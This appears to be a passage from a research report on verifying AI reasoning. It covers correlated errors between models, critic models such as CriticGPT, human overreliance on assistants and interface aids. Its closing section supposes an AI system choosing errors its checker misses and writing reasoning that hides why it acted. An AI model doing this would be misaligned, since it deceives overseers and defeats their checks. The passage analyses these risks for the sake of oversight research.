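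A developer can also send the uncertain cases to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, on the factual accuracy of sentences written by an AI system. A model judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid judgements that agreed with the majority. People rated the 280 sentences (out of 1,918) on which confidence was 62% or less. The model was right on 60.5% of those, and the human raters' majority verdict was right on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

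Confidence measured by agreement between attempts would be a poor way to detect a misconception that recurs across them. A model that adds back 20% of the sale price in 48 of 50 attempts would have a confidence of 96%, so no person would see the solution. Slips that vary from one attempt to the next would lower the model's confidence and reach a human reviewer much more often.

### Whether a second model helps

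A second model used as a checker may share the first model's misconceptions even if it comes from another company, because different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

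Other studies have also found strong correlations between models' errors. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Weaker models may explain some of the vote's shortfall, but a vote among 15 reasonably accurate models should have done much better if their errors had been independent.

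In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. If two checkers' misses were that closely correlated, adding the second would only reduce a 40% miss rate to about 34%. The figure doesn't transfer directly to checking, because a surprising event can make all forecasters wrong at once. But human forecasters face surprising events too, and the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among them.

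These results probably apply better to method errors than to slips. A multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong answer, much as the shirt problem has one tempting wrong method, whereas wrong sums are more varied.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested checking directly, with 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured what they call verifier gain:

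gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all the solver's answers that are right.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right and 16 wrong, so 77% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points over the solver alone. If the checker accepts 70% of the wrong answers instead, the gain drops to 6 points.

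Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking answers by other models in the same family, and most from checking answers by models in a different family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own. Training models to reason made them better at checking answers from other families but worse at improving on their own.

Shared misconceptions would explain this, but a simpler possible explanation is that models gain little from checking again once they have corrected the errors they can find. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models rechecked their work unprompted in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Separating slips from wrong methods would help distinguish the two explanations, but Lu and colleagues don't do this. If misconceptions are the main cause, the advantage of checking with a different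 family should be largest for method errors.

Their advice to use a different family need not conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models have similar errors, because that finding covers only questions that both models get wrong. A more accurate checker gets fewer questions wrong, so it can catch more errors overall even if the errors it misses are ones the solver also makes.

A checker that is weaker than the solver can also reject correct answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. If its own answer to a question was wrong, it marked the right answer as wrong. As solvers improve, these false alarms should become more common unless checkers improve too.

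### People working with critic models

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then rated critiques of it. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. These assisted critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints.

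These results don't show whether CriticGPT helped people find wrong methods, because McAleese and colleagues don't separate badly chosen algorithms from local coding errors. Most of the code was short, and they say they did not investigate bugs spread over many lines, where a bad plan would often show up.

OpenAI researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem was serious. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The 24% seems to cover only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Some reviewers may also have agreed because the critique was persuasive.

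False alarms take up reviewers' time. Suppose a critic catches 74 of the 100 faulty chains in the batch of 1,000, but also flags 10% of the 900 correct ones. Of its 164 flags, 90 are false. At ten minutes per chain, a reviewer would spend 15 hours on correct chains. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also invented more, and they could adjust a critique's length to catch more bugs or invent fewer. They didn't know which balance would be best for training.

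Some apparent false alarms are real errors that the labels missed. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports a manual review of proofs that the benchmark counted as correct but the checkers rejected. When the checker was GPT-5-mini or a stronger model, most of these proofs did contain a critical error that the checker had found. Smaller models rejected many proofs without a valid reason. *ProofCouncil*'s critic made a serious mistake of this kind when it rejected one solution at every stage, although the referees thought the solution was correct apart from minor revisions. Developers should therefore have someone examine a sample of the flags before adjusting a critic to raise fewer of them.

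People can also trust an assistant too much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an older OpenAI model, which they knew was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, mostly because they deferred to the model, but the model alone would have scored 75%.

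Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs to be replicated. The result suggests that critics could help people check methods. For example, a model could argue both that 20% of the sale price is the right amount to add and that it isn't, which would give a reviewer a reason to go back to the problem.

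The form of assistance mattered in Jain and colleagues' experiments too. On sentences where the model's confidence was low, showing raters its verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and selected evidence helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy of raters and model reached 91.3%. The benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience, and the more leading forms of assistance began to make them less accurate.

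A better layout can help people find errors even without a critic. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to grade-school problems. The planted errors were of the nine types from Li and colleagues. Students who read plain text found the step with the error 66.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for those who saw the solution as a diagram, with the problem beside it and each quantity in its own colour. This fits the idea that people miss errors because they don't go back to the problem, although the layout also made the steps easier to follow.

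The students' scores for judging whole solutions, which ranged from 73.5% for plain text to 85.6% for the diagram, are harder to interpret. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected them all would have scored 90%. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and response time, which is probably a copying error. The separate comparisons between layouts have different statistics, and they support an advantage for the diagram in locating errors.

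None of the experiments with AI assistance separately measures how it changes the number of slips and the number of method errors people miss. Researchers could fill this gap by giving reviewers some correct solutions and some with natural errors of both kinds, and showing half the reviewers a critic's comments. A critic that only catches errors a calculator would find could raise the total number caught without helping reviewers catch method errors.

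### Deception and hidden computation

These studies concern honest errors in reasoning that the checker can read. A system trying to get a false result past its checker could choose the kind of error the checker is worst at catching. In the opening illustration, the checker that is better at catching slips finds 74 of the 100 faulty chains. If every error were a method error, it would find 50, and a system that could pick out the hardest method errors would get even more past it. OpenAI's contractors came closest to testing this, because they tried to insert bugs that a critic would sometimes miss. This made the bugs harder to find, but the contractors did not try to defend them with misleading arguments.

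*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether a written account of a procedure sways models acting as overseers. In 19 test cases about compliance with rules, the overseers caught nearly all of the violations. However, they could always see a review that pointed out the violation, so the result doesn't show whether a convincing account could hide an error that no review had pointed out.

A written chain may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. A model could recall an answer and then write a derivation that passes every check in this section. This may not matter for a mathematical result, since a valid proof is valid however the model found it. It matters much more when an overseer reads the reasoning to learn why a system acted as it did, because a chain with a sound method and no slips could still omit the real reason.
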